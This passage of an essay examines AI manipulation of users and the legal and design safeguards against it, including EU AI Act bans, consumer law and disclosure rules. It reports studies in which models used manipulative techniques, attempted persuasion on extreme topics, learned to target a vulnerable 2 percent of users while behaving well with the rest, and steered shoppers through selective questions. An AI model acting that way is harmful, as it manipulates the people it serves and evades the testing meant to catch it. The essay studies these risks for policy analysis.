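These tests measure what a model can do for someone who tells it to manipulate. They provide little evidence about whether training on clicks or ratings has given a model its own incentive to influence people. One part of the 2025 test comes closer, using simulated conversations where the model only had to help a user decide. In those conversations, Gemini 3 Pro still used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on users' ratings, with no instruction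 to persuade, and would report results separately for the people most open to influence. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to target 2 percent of users and behave well with the rest. Among 421 participants, that would be about eight people, too few to shift the average.

Other developers run such assessments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes one for harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds independent outside testing to the company's own. Outsiders have also counted how often models attempt persuasion on extreme topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four leading models did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects. It found that newer GPT and Claude models had since improved and Gemini had got worse. Such counts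 are easy to repeat for each new model, but the results of Akbulut and colleagues give reason to doubt that they measure how many people a model would sway.

The threshold concerns misuse that causes severe harm, so an assistant that nudged millions of shoppers towards a slightly worse fitness tracker would probably fall below it, as would an app like Nora's.

| Safeguard | Influence it addresses | Evidence so far |
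|---|---|---|
| Penalty for preference shifts | Gradual steering towards tastes that are easier to satisfy | Simulated users |
| Path-specific objective | Changing people in order to raise later scores, but not side effects | Simulated users |
| Consent based on meta-preferences | Changes that the person would not welcome | Argument only |
| Separating answers from the system's actions | Bribes, leading questions and flattery aimed at the score | Mathematical argument and small simulations |
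| Asking again after rewards end | Answers and choices that last only as long as the payment | Argument only |
| Manipulation tests before release | Persuasion by a chat model that someone has told to manipulate | Experiments with more than 10,000 people, over single sessions |

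## Laws, disclosure and tools for users

Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI both leave out small harms to large numbers of people. Since February 2025, Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (paragraph a) and AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation (paragraph b). A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

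### An open offer under the AI Act

The European Commission explained how it interprets these bans in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, but its guidelines don't bind courts. A 2026 amendment added two bans on AI-generated sexual imagery, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, but paragraphs (a) and (b) still apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

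Paragraph (a) sets several conditions, and an offer is illegal only if it meets all of them. The table applies these conditions to the news reader's 5-dollar credit and to a free bet that a learning system sends to someone who is trying to give up gambling. Both people know exactly what they are being offered.

| Condition | The credit | The free bet |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not | Possibly, if the system picks the moment when she is least able to refuse |
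| Material distortion of behaviour | Unlikely, since it works as an ordinary discount | Probably, if it breaks her resolution |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | No | Arguable |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No | Yes, if she is likely to lose heavily |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when people know about a technique but can't resist it. The guidelines describe such techniques as exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Using an uplift model to send offers at two in the morning, because people respond more then, might fit that description. The ban can apply even if the company intended no harm, though the company has a defence if the effect was incidental and it had taken suitable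 precautions.

The legal test for distortion is whether the technique led someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Companies that run uplift trials measure this effect across groups of customers, so their results could become evidence against them. Because every discount that works changes some decisions, the guidelines require a substantial effect that goes beyond "lawful persuasion", meaning influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

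The credit gives the news reader a reason to choose the Courier, and she can still weigh that reason. Her decision would be less informed if the assistant hid who was funding the credit. The free bet is harder to classify, because the gambler has all the information she needs but her self-control fails. A court could hold that someone who can't resist an offer can't make an informed decision about it, or it could read "informed" more literally, as having the necessary information.

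The harm condition excludes most everyday steering. If a million readers each lost $3 a month, together they would lose $36 million a year, but none would suffer significant harm. The guidelines list scale and cumulative effects as factors in assessing harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effect on each individual must still be significant.

Paragraph (b) is in one respect easier to apply to open offers, because it requires neither a manipulative technique nor an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The system need only exploit a listed vulnerability in a way that materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* mentions one example from the guidelines, a game that gives children personalised, unpredictable rewards on an addictive schedule. This is close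 to the reward schedules that researchers have tested on adults. Another example in the guidelines is a system that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Tiredness and loneliness are not on the list of vulnerabilities, and it is uncertain whether a gambling problem would count as a disability.

In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argued that the Commission's original proposal overlooked ways of influencing people that behavioural science had documented, including preference change. They also argued that its idea of harm should cover lost time and the right to an unmanipulated opinion. Legislators later widened the ban to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects and economic harm. Under the guidelines, subliminal techniques can include those that influence how people form values and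 opinions.

This answers only part of the criticism, because neither paragraph treats a changed preference as a harm in itself. If a regulator investigated Nora's birdwatching app, it would have to show that the hidden timing of the feathers had harmed her significantly, but she would say that birdwatching was one of the best things in her life.

### Rules for ordinary selling

EU consumer law covers more cases than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The average-consumer standard is hard to apply to a message that an AI has written for one person.

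Since May 2022, EU rules have required traders to tell consumers when they use automated decisions to personalise a price. Consumer authorities led by those of Sweden and the Netherlands found that the dating app Tinder gave some users personalised discounts without telling them. In March 2024, the European Commission announced that Tinder had agreed to disclose the personalisation and the reasons for it, for example that a user had shown no interest at the standard price. A system that ranks customers by uplift, or how much an offer raises their chance of buying, would be likely to target such users. The authorities objected to the secrecy, and Tinder could keep making the offers as long as it explained them.

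The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but only on online platforms, so the ban does not cover a newspaper selling subscriptions on its own site. It also leaves out practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. The Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive and extend the ban to every trader with an online interface. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

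The proposal is more cautious about personalised offers. It would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out, so they would have a reason not to check. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't include one. However, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. That recognition could help a gambler who has just sworn to stop.

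A US federal rule comes close to forbidding the news reader's original deal. Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission has banned businesses from paying for consumer reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion. A company may still pay for a review if the reviewer is free to give any opinion. The rule covers published reviews, so it probably would not stop an assistant from paying for a private five-star rating that only its developers see.

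Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to label prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind minors to take breaks. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

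### What notices can do

Many of these rules rely on disclosure, but people often don't read what companies tell them. In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (2026), the economist Lionel Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in every thousand potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second.

Short labels are easier to notice but may not change much. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what readers chose. People may not know how far to discount advice from someone with a stake in their decision. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more,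 and the participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Their guesses were less accurate than when they knew nothing about the advisers' pay.

Language models may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but users still have to decide how much of the advice to ignore. An independent comparison of the two papers would help the news reader more than a notice that the Courier pays her assistant.

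Other notices leave out the information that matters. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Act's new transparency rules took effect on 2 August. They require providers to make clear that a chatbot is an AI, but users may still not know who pays its provider. New York's price label discloses that a seller used personal data, but not which data or what other buyers paid.

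Notices about rewards can also mislead users if they give only average odds. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to disclose the odds of receiving certain rewards, according to MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* (2026). Suppose Nora's app announced that users receive a feather on one visit in twelve. That could be true on average even if she gets one on every third visit when she is losing interest and hardly any when she is keen. An honest notice would have to explain how the app sets the odds.

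### Cooling-off periods, limits and off switches

A cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider after the pressure of a sale has passed. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, which should help someone who buys a subscription late at night and regrets it the next morning. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for companies to respect this right for all in-app purchases.

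The 14-day waiting period would help the news reader less, because her deal turns bad only if she forgets to switch back after the first month, when the 14 days are already over. A reminder just before the second payment would suit her better. A waiting period also can't undo a lost bet, and two weeks is unlikely to reverse a change in tastes that happened over two years.

Regulators can also limit the rewards themselves. Since 19 January 2026, betting companies in Great Britain may not require customers to stake more than ten times the value of a bonus before withdrawing winnings from it. On games that keep 4 percent of stakes on average, a customer who met a fifty-fold requirement on a 10-pound bonus would stake 500 pounds and lose an average of 20 pounds. Under the new limit, the requirement would be at most 100 pounds, with an average loss of 4 pounds.

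| Requirement | Total stakes | Average loss | Bonus minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times the bonus | £500 | £20 | −£10 |
| 10 times the bonus | £100 | £4 | +£6 |

This simple calculation assumes that the customer completes the requirement. In that case, the cap can turn a bad deal into a good one, which also makes the offer more tempting. The cap does not restrict who receives a bonus or when, so a company can still send one to the customers who find it hardest to refuse. Ambuehl's experiments gave little support for capping the size of payments. A ban on sending bonuses to people who have recently tried to stop would address the gambler's problem more directly.

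The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch for features such as autoplay and engagement streaks, so Nora could turn off her 600-day streak. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which matters because Nora never buys anything from the app. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that off switches leave people to protect themselves from features that companies have tested for how well they hold attention. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings and frustrated users.

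The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted the features to be opt-in. Respondents were not a random sample, and this figure leaves out those who opposed action. Still, defaults matter most for someone like Nora, who has come to dread losing her streak and is unlikely to look for the setting that turns streaks off. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists turning streaks off by default among the recommended protections for children.

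Since May 2025, betting companies in Great Britain have had to ask customers to opt in to direct marketing separately for each kind of product and each channel, such as email or text. In an Australian trial, bettors who opted out of direct marketing reported placing fewer bets and experiencing less harm, though the groups may not have been comparable.

### Making an assistant loyal

A duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the interests of the person it serves first, as lawyers must with their clients. Such a duty would cover all of an assistant's advice, whether or not the user noticed a disclosure label.

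The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover software that can make purchases by itself. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains that users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Whatever the user chose, the agent would have to ask for confirmation and disclose the conflict of interest if a merchant paid its provider for proposing a contract, or if the provider had another conflict involving that merchant. With confirmations turned off, an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy groceries without asking, unless the shop also paid its provider a commission.

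This provision is closer to a disclosure rule with a consent step than to a duty of loyalty, which is what William Fry's lawyers call it. The agent could still recommend the Courier to someone who would be better off with the Ledger, as long as it mentioned the fee and she agreed. The provision concerns agents that conclude contracts, so an assistant that only gives advice might fall outside it. It covers only conflicts involving a merchant, not an assistant's incentive to flatter users for high ratings.

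An agent can steer a user without making a false statement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine how an agent might steer users through the questions it asks. If the assistant asks the news reader about price and sport but never about foreign coverage, the Courier may look like the better match, and her confirmation will be based on an incomplete account of what she wants.

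A stricter duty would forbid the assistant's provider from taking money from merchants. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant for buyers should not earn commissions from merchants, and that brands wanting to sell should run a separate agent, clearly labelled as their own. At the end of 2012, Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommended to ordinary savers. Customers had to pay for advice instead, and a later official review found that many people with modest sums struggled to find any they could afford. A ban on commissions for AI agents could likewise mean that only people who can pay get the assistants that best serve their users.

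### AI on the customer's side

Page takes a more hopeful view of AI and influence. He describes customers as being in an arms race with companies, with only their own brains to help them. He expects AI to help them search for products, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong. He gives the example of Theo Miller, a writer who subscribed to the New York Times online but could cancel only by phone. Miller kept putting off the call, which an AI assistant could have made for him, and the payments stopped only when someone stole his credit card.

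Page's argument is strong where companies profit when customers find things difficult or confusing. Suppose a newspaper gives every new subscriber a 5-dollar credit, and half of them forget to cancel and pay 12 dollars more than they meant to. That brings in an average of 6 dollars per new subscriber, which covers the credit. If AI assistants cut the share who forget to a quarter, the average would fall to 3 dollars and the offer would lose money. The newspaper would have to attract subscribers in some other way, perhaps by improving what it publishes. Readers who always cancelled on time would no longer get the free 5 dollars.

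An assistant can protect people in this way only if it works for them, which depends partly on who pays for it. Users can pay subscriptions, merchants can pay commissions, or advertisers can pay the company that provides the agent. Meta, which has long earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, introduced a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. A provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to favour particular merchants, but it still profits from making the agent hard to give up.

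Shopping agents also need access to shops' sites. Amazon had obtained an injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a US appeals court vacated it in August 2026. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. Lawyers at William Fry see the same idea in the European proposal, which treats an agent following a consumer's instructions as acting on the consumer's behalf.

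Sellers can also try to influence the agents. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites work by Allouah and others showing that shopping agents respond differently to sponsored labels and to a platform's endorsements. If an agent distrusts adverts but trusts a "recommended" badge, whoever awards the badges can still influence its choices. Sellers might also make up lost profits from people who have no assistant. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) explores this possibility in a simulated market.

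Even a loyal and capable agent is better at correcting beliefs and finding cheaper options than at dealing with engineered preferences. It can compare the Courier with the Ledger and cancel whichever its user no longer wants. But if Nora asks for help with her streak, an agent that simply follows instructions will serve the engineered preference by reminding her at 11.45 to look for a pigeon.
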